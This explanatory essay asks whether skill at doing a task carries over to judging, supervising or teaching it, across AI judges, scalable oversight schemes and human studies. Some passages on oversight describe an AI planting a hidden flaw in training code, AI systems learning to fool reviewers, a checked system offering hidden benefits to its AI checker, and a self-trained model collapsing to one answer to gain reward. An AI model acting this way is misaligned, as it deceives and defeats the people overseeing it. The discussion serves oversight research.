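# Does skill at a task carry over into skill at supervising or teaching it?

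## The skills being compared, and why AI oversight depends on them

Carry-over is the extent to which skill at doing a task brings skill at judging, correcting or teaching it. Schools, firms and sports clubs rely on it when they pick teachers, managers and coaches from people who do the work well. AI developers rely on it when they use one AI model to grade or train another. Several plans for controlling very capable AI systems would also rely on it, by having each generation of systems help people supervise the next.

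### Five skills in one task

A lecturer asks students to prove that if the square of a whole number n is even, then n is even. One student writes, "Suppose n is even. Then n = 2k for some whole number k, so n² = 4k², which is even." Every step is correct, but the student has proved the converse, that even numbers have even squares, instead of the statement the lecturer set.

Performing, or solving, means doing the task, in this case writing a valid proof, for example by showing that the square of an odd number is always odd. Judging means deciding whether the student's proof is right, or which of two proofs is better. Critiquing means locating and explaining the fault, here that the student assumed the conclusion. Teaching means acting so that the student becomes better at proofs. A lecturer who knows that beginners confuse a statement with its converse might point out that every multiple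 of 4 is even, but not every even number is a multiple of 4. Supervising means being responsible for the student's work by judging it, correcting it or training the student, who may be the better mathematician.

One person can have some of these skills and lack others. A lecturer who rejects the flawed proof because it looks too short has judged it correctly without knowing what is wrong with it. Another lecturer could write a valid proof in a minute and still accept the flawed one because each line looks familiar.

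AI models can also have some of these skills without others. A large language model is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform language tasks, such as translating or summarising (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). According to *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), a language model that cannot reliably produce feedback on an attempted solution from scratch can find the logical gaps when given a reference solution. So to give useful feedback, such a model may often need a correct solution to compare with, which someone else can supply.

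*Hard2Verify* (2025) compared how well three language models wrote and judged long, open-ended mathematics solutions, work much like the lecturer's pile of proofs. Human annotators marked every step, and each model then marked the steps of its own solutions. On all but a few problems, a model judged a larger share of the steps accurately than it had written correctly. A model that accepted every step would get the same score for judging as for writing, so only the amount by which the judging score is higher is a sign of skill at judging.

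### Three senses of carry-over

The claim that good performers make good judges can mean three things. Carry-over across agents means that the people or models that perform better also judge better. Carry-over item by item means that a single agent judges well on the particular questions it can solve. Carry-over through training means that improving one skill improves the other.

A small calculation shows how far the across-agents and item-by-item senses can diverge. Suppose two models face 100 questions. Each question comes with somebody else's answer, and after trying the question itself the model must decide whether that answer is right. Model A solves 80 questions and judges 80 answers correctly. Model B solves 50 and judges 50 correctly, which is no better than tossing a coin. The better solver is plainly the better judge. Here is one way in which A's results could break down:

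| Model A | Judged correctly | Judged wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions A solved | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Questions A did not solve | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A correctly judges 64 of the 80 questions it solved and 16 of the 20 it didn't, which is 80 per cent of each group. Knowing that A solved a question therefore doesn't help an observer predict whether A judged it correctly. With the same totals, A could both solve and correctly judge anywhere from 60 to 80 questions. At 80, it judges correctly every question it can solve and gets all the others wrong. At 60, it judges correctly all 20 questions it can't solve, but only 75 per cent of those it can.

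Among real models, those that are better at solving problems also tend to be better at judging answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared solving and judging accuracy on three benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.80 for mathematics, 0.71 for general knowledge and 0.90 for programming, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relation. Larger models tended to be better at both, so size or general ability may partly explain the correlation. It also cannot show that solving a given problem helps a model to judge it.

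The link between solving and judging is less clear on individual questions. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, had models pick the better of two responses to questions that the models also had to solve. On average, the better solvers judged better. Yet the models picked the wrong response on 14 to 37 per cent of the questions they could solve, a share that Sun and colleagues call the solve-to-judge gap. This gap is hard to interpret without the error rate on questions the model cannot solve. Model A in the table has a gap of 20 per cent, but its solving and judging are unconnected because its error rate is the same on the questions it cannot solve. Sun and colleagues also offer evidence that knowing the answer helps. When they put the correct answer into the instructions, judging accuracy rose to about 95 per cent for every model. They attribute the gap to models solving questions less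 well while judging than when asked to solve them.

Anyone making the item-by-item comparison also has to account for the base rate, meaning the share of the judged work that is right. A judge that accepts every answer without checking scores 90 per cent on a set where nine answers in ten are right, and 30 per cent where three in ten are right. The questions a judge can solve tend to be easy ones that other models also get right, so this judge will appear to do better on the questions it can solve.

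Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found a pattern of this kind in 11 models that judged answers on 21 tasks. They conclude, however, that the question-by-question link between solving and judging is only weak, and that most of the apparent link comes from the answers being judged. On one multiple-choice benchmark, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had a judging score of 90.8 out of 100 on questions it could answer and 35.3 on questions it could not. (The score combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the judge accepts.) But when Lin and colleagues also split the questions by whether the judged answer was right, most judges did well on right answers and much worse on wrong ones, even on questions they could solve themselves. All 11 models accepted more answers than were right.

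Testing whether training in one skill improves another requires an experiment, because a correlation doesn't show which skill affects the other. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for desirable outputs and penalises it for undesirable ones. They trained three language models to solve mathematics problems, then tested how well each judged another model's solutions. Judging accuracy changed by +0.4, −4.6 and +4.4 percentage points. When they instead trained the same models only to judge, judging accuracy rose by 5 to 17 points, and the models solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. During the judging runs, they kept the numbers of right and wrong answers equal so that a model could not collect rewards by accepting everything. In this experiment, skill carried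 over more readily from judging to solving than from solving to judging. The models were small even by the standards of the time, however, and larger ones may behave differently.

### Where AI development relies on carry-over

Reinforcement learning needs a source of rewards. For a sum or a short program, a simple rule can supply them by comparing the output with a known answer or running a test, so nobody has to judge the output. No such rule exists for an essay, a summary or a piece of medical advice.

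One solution is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers, developers train a model to predict which answer people will prefer, and that model scores new answers during training. Another is a model judge, a language model that receives written instructions, a question and one or more answers, and returns a verdict. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a single human comparison in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, while a leading model's verdict costs less than a cent.

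At those prices, AI feedback has spread through training. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model critiques and revises its own answers using a list of written principles. A model then uses the same principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices replace human choices as training data. More recently, developers have turned to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for one particular prompt. If a prompt requests five museum objects, the criteria might be that the answer lists exactly five and that each comes from a different culture. A model often writes the rubric, and a model judge uses it to grade each training answer.

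A developer who adopts any of these methods assumes that the judge's verdicts are good enough to learn from. Often the only support for this assumption is carry-over across agents, since people frequently choose a judge by its task scores or leaderboard rank, as Lin and colleagues point out. Choosing this way may well find the better judge on average, but it doesn't show which answers the judge will get wrong, and training uses each verdict individually. Lambert offers the rule of thumb that human feedback is noisy with little bias, while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. Bias is the bigger problem for training because random errors tend to cancel over many examples, whereas a judge that always overrates confident prose will teach the model to write it.

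Lambert also notes that developers now train the leading models extensively for judging, so most users do not need to build their own judge. If a recent model both solves and judges well, its developer may have trained both skills, in which case its performance is weak evidence of carry-over from one to the other.

All of this becomes harder when people cannot check the work. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, describe a dependency trap in which people most want help from AI systems where expert human judgement is unreliable or scarce, yet need human judgement to be confident that the systems are reliable there. Scalable oversight is the study of how a weaker supervisor can reliably oversee a stronger system. Two proposals from 2018 shaped the field, and both use the previous system as part of the supervisor for each new one.

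The first to appear was iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, designed for questions that a person cannot answer alone and whose answers that person cannot check. It repeats a cycle:

1. A person takes a hard question and splits it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of the current model answer the smaller questions.
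3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the hard question.
4. Training adjusts the model to give that combined answer directly, without the person or the splitting.

At first the model answers at random, so the person does all the work and the model learns to answer the easiest questions. The person can then use the model's answers to those questions to answer slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. Training the model on the team's answers is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns by imitating the outputs of a more capable teacher, in this case the team.

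The assumption at each step is that a person coordinating several copies of the model does better than one copy alone. Christiano and colleagues stress that the advantage can be slight and the teamwork inefficient, since the model can learn from even a slightly better answer. In the scheme's basic form, the model only answers questions smaller than the original one. The person splits the original question and combines the answers, and those skills turn the model's performance into supervision. Christiano and colleagues expect that a sophisticated model could eventually take over some of the splitting as well.

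Their own test used five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. One task was to find where an item ends up after a deck of up to 64 items has gone through the same shuffle dozens of times. The program splits this into two questions: where the item is after half the shuffles, and where it would go from there after the other half. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as it did from the true answers, so the cycle can work when good splits exist. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the experiment could not show whether people can find such splits for a question like which of two transit systems a city should build.

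*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling a month later. A user's feedback trains a reward model, which trains a first AI system by reinforcement learning. That system helps the user evaluate a second system's work, the second helps with a third, and so on. The paper's example is a system that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take the user far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar and report on how the characters develop, and the user relies on their reports to reward or reject the draft.

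The scheme assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. This is clearest for puzzles like Sudoku, but *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) observes that on questions of fact, judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. The scheme also assumes that helping to evaluate the novel is a simpler and narrower task than writing it, and that the assistants together cover everything that matters. If no assistant checks the pacing, for example, nothing stops the author system from pacing the novel badly.

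Leike and colleagues would train the assistants specifically for evaluation, rather than assume that a system which writes good novels can also review them. If a developer uses last year's best model to grade this year's training answers, and nobody has trained that model to judge, the developer is relying on its skill at answering to carry over to grading.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether errors accumulate from one generation of AI systems to the next. If each generation kept 95 per cent of the previous generation's correct judgements and nothing restored the rest, 77 per cent would remain after five steps. Leike and colleagues suggest that groups of systems, or systems trained to find one another's mistakes, might instead reduce the errors at each step.

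## What theory predicts about checking and teaching

### Ryle and Polanyi on skill

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) argued that understanding what another person is doing requires some competence at that kind of activity. A spectator who cannot play chess sees the pieces move as clearly as a player does but cannot tell a clever move from a stupid one. Similarly, a critic of embroidery must at least know how to sew. Ryle was arguing against the view that a spectator infers hidden mental events from the visible moves. He objected that nobody could ever confirm such inferences, since on that view nobody can look into another mind, yet chess players plainly do follow each other's games.

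Ryle argues that doing a task and following someone else's performance of it are "merely different exercises of knowledge of the tricks of the same trade". A person who knows how to tie a clove hitch uses that knowledge to tie one, spot a clumsy attempt, work out which slip caused a bad knot, and instruct pupils. Ryle also counts judging among the signs of skill. When a drunk makes one brilliant chess move, spectators put it down to luck, partly because he would not applaud the same move from another player. If Ryle is right, people who can perform a task almost certainly have some ability to judge it, because a person who could not tell good work from bad would hardly have the skill at all.

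He adds, however, that judging takes less competence than performing, so a good drama critic may be a mediocre actor. A person who can both perform and judge may still be unable to put criticisms or lessons into words. A well-trained sailor boy, for example, can tie complex knots and tell whether someone else is tying them properly, but probably cannot describe how to do it.

Ryle's condition is only a minimum, so it gives no reason to expect the best of several competent players to be the best judge. It also concerns following a performance, which is different from checking a result. For example, someone who has never sewn can still see that a button has fallen off.

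*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) offers an explanation of the sailor boy's trouble. Polanyi argues that a skilled performer relies on the parts of a performance while attending to the whole. A batsman who looks at his bat instead of the ball misses the stroke. A cyclist can keep her balance without being able to say how, and may even be entirely wrong about how she does it. Polanyi also cites an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The participants came to expect the shock at the right syllables, but named the wrong ones when questioned. An expert's account of a skill may therefore be false as well as incomplete.

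People who judge work can also struggle to explain their judgements. Doctors recognise diseases and taxonomists recognise insects by features they cannot fully list, which is why medical students must practise at the bedside as well as read the textbook. So someone can judge work reliably but still be poor at explaining what is wrong with it.

According to Polanyi, instructions can teach a skill only because the pupil makes an intelligent effort to carry them out, and a pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not say. Studying a skill can reveal some of the movements in it and help in training, but the pupil still has to find the knack of combining them. On this view, the result of a lesson depends on both what the teacher can do and what the pupil can work out. Neither philosopher took measurements or gave a way to predict how much of a skill will carry over.

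### Answers that are easy to check

For some tasks, a judge needs almost none of the performer's skill. Suppose a delivery company wants a round trip through 20 towns that is shorter than 1,000 kilometres. Anyone who can add can check whether a proposed route visits every town and is short enough. Finding such a route is much harder. Twenty towns allow about 61 million billion round trips, and although clever methods avoid trying them all, nobody knows a method that stays fast on every map as the number of towns grows.

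Computer scientists place this problem in a class called NP. Roughly, NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check. "Quick" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer quickly from scratch. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some answers are quick to check but not quick to find, but nobody has proved it.

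Now suppose the company asks whether the planner's route is the shortest possible. Adding up the distances is no longer enough. Anyone who finds a shorter route can quickly prove that the planner's isn't the shortest. But proving that it is the shortest means ruling out every other route, and nobody knows a kind of proof for this that would always be short and quick to check. Even a planner who has found the best route may therefore be unable to convince anyone that it is the best. Many judgements that matter in practice also require ruling out every alternative, such as the judgement that a program has no security holes.

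Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit primes and asking somebody to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding the pair is practically impossible. In cases like this, skill at finding answers doesn't help predict who can check them, because almost everyone can.

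### Judging by solving the problem again

When no quick check exists, a judge can solve the problem too and accept the submission only if the two answers match. The judge's answer is right with probability p, and the submitted answer is right with probability q. Two wrong answers to the same question match with probability c. This model assumes that each question has one right answer and that the judge's errors are independent of the solver's.

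With p = 0.8, q = 0.6 and c = 0.25, the possible outcomes are:

| Judge's own answer | Submitted answer | Verdict | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Accept (correct) | 48% |
| Right | Wrong | Reject (correct) | 32% |
| Wrong | Right | Reject (mistaken) | 12% |
| Wrong | Wrong, but different | Reject (correct) | 6% |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | Accept (mistaken) | 2% |

A judge who solves the problem correctly always reaches the correct verdict. A judge who gets it wrong is still correct if the submission is wrong in a different way. The judge's accuracy is therefore

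p + (1 − p)(1 − q)(1 − c),

which is 86 per cent here. On a yes-or-no question there is only one way to be wrong, so c is 1 and accuracy falls to 80 per cent, the same as the judge's accuracy at solving.

This method would produce strong carry-over from solving to judging. With the values of q and c in the table, each 10-point gain in solving accuracy would raise judging accuracy by 7 points. The judge would also never err on a question it had solved. Sun and colleagues' models did err on such questions, so they cannot have been solving and comparing consistently.

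The judge does not need to be as good as the solver. If the judge's accuracy, p, falls to 0.5 while the solver's stays at 0.6, about 86 per cent of the accepted answers are right, because two workers who solve a problem independently seldom arrive at the same wrong answer. However, the judge also rejects half of the right answers.

Independence is a strong assumption, since questions that are hard for one solver tend to be hard for another. Suppose instead that the solver also gets wrong every question the judge gets wrong, with the table's other values unchanged. Accuracy rises to 95 per cent because the judge no longer rejects any right answers, but the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, rises from 5 to 12.5 per cent. That rate would reach 100 per cent if the judge made exactly the same mistakes as the solver, because it would then accept every answer.

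Training can push a model towards that extreme. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each mathematics problem 32 times and rewarded the answers that matched the most common one. On two of three training sets, the model's best accuracy on separate test problems was about the same as that of a model trained on the true answers. On the third set, accuracy rose for about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The model had begun to give nearly the same final answer to every question, so its answers agreed and earned the full reward. Shafayat and colleagues point out that developers can use a few problems with known answers to tell when to stop training.

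Checking an answer by solving the problem and comparing results also fails when many different answers are good. Two excellent essays on the same question will not match, and neither will two sound programs. If two right answers matched only one time in ten, the judge in the table would be right about 43 per cent of the time, which is worse than accepting every answer. Checking such work calls for tests, written criteria or the ability to follow somebody else's approach, which Ryle described.

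### How much a judge adds to a solver

A judge's accuracy is an awkward measure of its usefulness, because users care about the quality of the work it accepts. Verifier gain is the accuracy of the answers a judge accepts minus the solver's accuracy without the judge.

If a solver gets 60 out of 100 answers right, and a judge accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, the judge accepts 54 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The share of answers that are right rises from 60 per cent to about 82 per cent among those accepted, a gain of about 22 percentage points. If the judge accepted 60 per cent of the wrong answers instead, 24 would get through and the gain would shrink to about 9 points, even though the judge is just as good at recognising right answers. A judge who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate does not raise this share, however high that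 rate is.

The gain also depends on the solver's accuracy. If the solver is right 90 per cent of the time, the better of these two judges raises accuracy by only 6 points, to 96 per cent.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define a related quantity, the generation–verification gap. A judge g scores each output of a model f, and a rule w turns the scores into weights. Outputs with larger weights then count for more. If J stands for average quality, the gap is

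gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f).

The judge may be the same model as the solver. In the special case where the judge accepts or rejects answers outright, every weight is 1 or 0. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room left for improvement. They note that a solver with 99 per cent accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, and that its few remaining errors are likely to be subtle.

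On a single question, verifier gain and the generation–verification gap are equal when the judge only accepts or rejects answers. Over many questions they can differ, because the gap reweights answers within each question, whereas verifier gain pools accepted answers across questions. Suppose a solver is right 90 per cent of the time on easy questions and 30 per cent on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A judge accepts a random 90 per cent of answers to easy questions and a random 10 per cent of answers to hard ones, without reading them. The accepted answers are 84 per cent right, a verifier gain of 24 points, but the generation–verification gap is zero. This judge is useful only to someone who can leave hard questions unanswered.

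Song and colleagues show that a judge can produce a positive gap without being very good, as long as the weights correlate positively with true quality on every question. Training the solver on the reweighted outputs will improve it if it learns to reproduce them closely. Very small models mostly failed to produce a positive gap when judging their own outputs. The guarantee also covers only the solver's current outputs. As training changes the solver, its outputs may drift towards the kinds of answer the judge overrates.

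### Is evaluation generally easier than generation?

If checking a task is easier than doing it, people may be able to supervise AI systems that outperform them. Jan Leike, first author of the recursive reward modelling proposal, relies heavily on this principle in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He wants AI systems to do most of the research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, while people concentrate on evaluating the results.

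His evidence is mostly from ordinary life. Football crowds can see who is winning, and shoppers can compare phones that they could not build. He also cites a research example, an experiment at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. He estimates that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours to write and about 12 hours to review, yet committees agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject. But two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, and committees can also agree on a mistake. Still, the committees did better than chance, and reviewing a paper took about a hundredth of the time needed to write it.

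John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that examples like these come from a biased sample. In the discussion under Wentworth (2022), *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that people notice and pay for work that is easy to check. Leike's own example of nutritional supplements supports him, since few shoppers can test a supplement and many supplements on the market lack the promised ingredients. Paul Christiano, who proposed iterated amplification, defends the everyday examples in the same discussion. He says they are relevant because they come from situations in which people want to delegate work, and the question is about delegating work to AI.

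Leike also cites the belief that P and NP differ. Wentworth objects that NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the belief shows at most that checking is easier than solving where checking is easy. In his counterexample, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. A commenter gives a simpler case, the reverse of Cook's example. Multiplying two primes is easy, but confirming that a stranger's large number is the product of exactly two primes means factoring it.

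Christiano replies that a judge can set requirements that make work easier to check. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches high and gets one that barely qualifies can ask for a taller pile. A customer can reject any program that does not obviously stop. The maker of the large number can hand over its two prime factors, which makes a nearly impossible check trivial. Christiano seems to be right, at least when the producer can supply a proof and has no reason to mislead, so the ease of checking depends partly on what the judge may demand along with the work.

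Checking may be harder when the producer has a reason to mislead. In an earlier discussion of Leike's plan, *[Link] A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), Wentworth argued that training AI systems to produce proposals that look good to reviewers also trains them to fool reviewers. He reasoned that few of the possible ten-page documents that look like good proposals are good, so a search for good-looking proposals will mostly find bad ones. Christiano answered that the same reasoning would imply that almost all persuasive work by humans is worthless, which it isn't. He accepted that fooling a reviewer is easier when the review is short, but he expects honest work to become the easier option when the review is long and informed critics look for holes. Wentworth replied that human authors can also inspect the reasoning behind their own proposals, whereas a reviewer of an AI system's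 proposal may see plausible reasoning that the system never followed.

Leike concedes part of this, giving the example of a malicious AI system that writes training code and plants a hidden flaw by controlling the source of random numbers. A reviewer who does not know this is possible will miss it. If reviewers fear that code contains a trap, they also cannot safely run it, and rewriting it from scratch may be easier than finding the flaw. Ryle noticed something similar in games and crafts. The opening movements of one knot can be identical to those of another, so a skilled watcher may draw the wrong conclusion, and a player who feints relies on that mistake.

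Checking work can be easier than producing it and still be too hard to do well. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is sound, and that a reviewer accepts 90 per cent of sound proposals and 1 per cent of unsound ones. Reviewing would be far easier than writing a sound proposal, yet about 92 per cent of the accepted proposals would be unsound. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guessed that Christiano believes checking is generally easy in an absolute sense. Christiano replied that this did not describe his view at all.

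How easy checking has to be depends on how much harm a missed error would do. Wentworth argues that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers need not catch every problem. If missing one carried a death sentence, he says, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replied that under the same penalty for errors, nobody would feel competent to write papers either. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching each problem is enough for delegating work to AI. That seems reasonable for work that people can correct later, but it is much less reassuring for a single irreversible decision.

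Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), discusses irreversible decisions in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, last updated in 2025. He argues that a powerful AI will consider options that people have not thought of, and that the world is too complicated for people to trace what its plans will do. If people can fully understand a plan's effects in advance, he says, the AI that made it must be much weaker than people are in that field. He concludes that people cannot check any plan powerful enough to keep the world safe from AI. He compares human reviewers to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the design of an air conditioner and cannot understand why the air comes out cold.

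But that person could build the machine and feel the air. Yudkowsky's argument is strongest where people cannot safely test something before relying on it. It also assumes that an AI capable of helping would already be trying to deceive people. Christiano wrote in the discussion of Leike's plan that he had never found this compelling or seen Yudkowsky properly explain it. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* takes a middle position, that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

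Much of the remaining disagreement is about AI assistance. In the same discussion of his plan, Leike thought it unlikely that unaided people could reliably keep out bad alignment proposals. He was more hopeful about a weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at producing them. His talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* explains why assistance might matter so much. Finding a subtle bug in a large program is hard, but once somebody points to a suspect line, it is much easier to decide whether it is a bug.

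Wentworth doubts that this always holds. He notes that juries are unreliable, which suggests that jurors can fail to see a flaw in one lawyer's case even after the other lawyer exposes it. Another commenter pointed out that juries may go wrong for other reasons, such as unclear instructions. Christiano preferred the example of software, where running an attack settles whether a weakness is real. He examined entries from a contest for programs with hidden malicious behaviour and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. But pointing out real flaws proves only that those flaws exist. If a helper finds none, the reviewer is left with the claim that there are none, which is like the planner's claim that no shorter route exists.

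*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to test such claims, based on the theory of interactive proofs. In an interactive proof, a checker with little computing power puts unpredictable questions to a much stronger prover, who will probably contradict itself if its claim is false. In a debate, two strong AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. For example, they might disagree about whether White can force a win from a certain chess position. A full proof would have to cover every possible reply by Black and would be far too long to read. But if the two systems play the game out perfectly, one as White and the other as Black, a judge who knows only the rules can see who was right from the final position. A long argument works the same way. The opponent picks out a step that it thinks is false, the two systems argue about that step,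 and the judge eventually has to settle only a small point. With perfect play, a judge limited to quick computations could settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. That class includes the shortest-route question, whereas a judge who simply reads one system's proof can settle only questions in NP. Real debaters do not play perfectly, and a dishonest one might build an argument whose faulty step neither side can find.

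Debate also requires the two systems to remain opponents. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent systems to cooperate with each other. He suggests that a system designing a machine could hide something in the design that benefits the system checking it, giving the checker a reason to approve. The threat is greatest if both systems can recognise such an offer and the human judge cannot.

### How many examples a teacher needs

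Teaching requires changing what somebody else knows, which takes more than knowing the right answer. Goldman and Kearns made this precise in *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995). In their setting, a learner knows that the correct rule belongs to some set of possible rules, and the teacher supplies correctly labeled examples. The examples teach a rule if no other rule in the set fits them all. The teaching dimension of the set is the smallest number of examples that can teach its hardest rule.

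Suppose 1,000 positions are in a row, with every position up to some threshold labeled "no" and every position after it labeled "yes". If the last "no" is at position 700, a teacher can show a learner that 700 is "no" and 701 is "yes". Those two examples determine the other 998 labels. A learner who chooses which positions to ask about can find the threshold in about ten questions by starting in the middle and halving the possibilities each time. A learner who sees positions at random would need about 1,500 examples on average to see both 700 and 701.

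The teacher's advantage comes from knowing where the threshold is and knowing that the learner expects a single threshold. Someone who performs the task well needs only the first. Suppose the learner thinks the "yes" positions might form a band that ends before position 1,000. The same two examples don't show where the band ends, and a cautious learner who labels only position 701 "yes" will get the remaining 299 positions wrong. A third example, showing that position 1,000 is also "yes", would fix this. If the learner thinks any pattern is possible, the teacher has to label all 1,000 positions. A learner who cannot tell position 700 from position 701 will learn nothing from the pair that the theory recommends.

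So the same lesson can be perfect for one learner and nearly useless for another, even though the teacher knows the task completely. An expert who assumes that learners generalise as experts do will pick too few examples, or the wrong ones, and may not find out without seeing the learner's mistakes.

*Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (Chuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studied this problem with a simulated dog. The dog lives on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end, and starts on the tile next to the door. The teacher gives rewards and punishments until the dog has learned to head for the door from every tile. Rewarding each step towards the door fails because the dog goes straight there and never visits the other tiles. An ideal teacher first leads the dog to the leftmost tile, using as little reward and punishment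 as possible, and then teaches it to go right from each tile.

The dog learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. Two settings control how quickly the dog revises its estimates and how much it values later rewards compared with immediate ones. Chuang and colleagues calculated that a teacher who knows the dog's learning rule and can see its estimates needs about 11 steps on average to teach it. They also proved that such a teacher can teach dogs with different settings equally fast.

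They then recruited 791 people online, none of whom knew the learning rule. The participants taught fairly efficiently when the dog revised its estimates quickly and put little value on later rewards, but even then they fell short of the ideal teacher. Showing them how each possible reward or punishment would change the dog's estimates helped only weakly. The comparison is slightly unfair to the participants, because the analysis left out the 9 per cent of dogs that learned in fewer steps than the ideal teacher needs, on the grounds that they had probably been lucky. Lack of skill at the task can hardly explain the shortfall, since anyone can see that a dog standing to the left of a door should walk right. The participants didn't have a good enough idea of how this particular dog learned.

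## Laboratory experiments on people: do skilled performers advise and judge well?

### Advice from the best players

Everyone who taught the simulated dog knew where the dog should go, so that experiment could not show whether better performers make better teachers. Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022), in *Tips From the Top*, tested this in a series of studies with 8,693 adults. Their main task was Word Scramble, a game in which players have 60 seconds to find as many words as possible in a four-by-four grid of letters. Each word must have at least three letters, be formed from touching tiles, and use no tile twice. Proper nouns don't count.

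In the experiment described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, 100 people played six rounds and then wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people played one round, after which a random selection of them read advice from a randomly chosen adviser. All 2,085 then played five more rounds. Assigning advisers at random prevented the keenest players from choosing the best performers, which could have made those players' extra progress look like the effect of good advice.

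Players did better after reading advice, but advice from top performers helped no more, on average, than advice from others. A similar study with darts had similar results. The top performers had expected their advice to be the most helpful, and the players who read it thought so too, although they knew nothing about its writers.

To find out what had impressed the readers, Levari and colleagues had two research assistants who did not know the hypotheses score the advice on seven properties, such as how articulate and how authoritative it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice, and top performers made more suggestions. That number did not correlate with how much the advice actually helped. In this game, at least, a learner's opinion of the advice was a poor guide to its quality.

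Levari and colleagues offer several explanations. A natural batter who has played baseball since childhood may not think to mention balance or grip. Good players may also struggle to put what they know into words. Or a player with only 60 seconds may be able to use just one or two tips. If the last explanation is right, the top performers did have more to teach, but the experiment was too short for the extra advice to help. Young (2022) similarly suggests in *Top performers don't always provide the best advice* that players might have gained more from a long list of good suggestions if they had had more time to absorb it.

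The "top performers" here were the best of 100 people who had played for six minutes, so the result is weak evidence about professionals. A study with 100 advisers also cannot rule out a weak relation, because a measured correlation of zero is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.2 and 0.2. Levari and colleagues claim only that people overvalue top performers' advice in at least some domains, not that an adviser's performance is never informative. They also limit the claim to advice on how to do something, so an investor who cannot teach anyone to invest may still know which shares to buy.

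### What experts expect novices to find hard

An expert who cannot tell what a novice will find difficult has an expert blind spot. To look for one, Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, asked 48 trainee secondary-school teachers to judge how difficult students would find various algebra problems. The trainees ranked six problems from easiest to hardest. The problems below are invented, but they follow the same plan:

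| | Arithmetic: the result is unknown | Algebra: the starting number is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | (55 − 20) ÷ 5 = x | 5x + 20 = 55 |
| Word equation | Take 20 from 55, then divide by 5. What is the answer? | Multiply a number by 5, add 20, and the answer is 55. What is the number? |
| Story | Ana earned $55. She subtracted $20 in tips and divided the rest by her 5 hours. What was her hourly wage? | Ana multiplied her hourly wage by her 5 hours, added $20 in tips and got $55. What was her hourly wage? |

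*Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) reports earlier results on such problems from two groups of ninth-graders (76 and 171 students) who had completed a year of algebra. The students solved fewer than 30 per cent of the equations but more than half of the problems in words. Yet the trainees who had studied more mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve problems in words. This held regardless of the trainees' programme or what they planned to teach.

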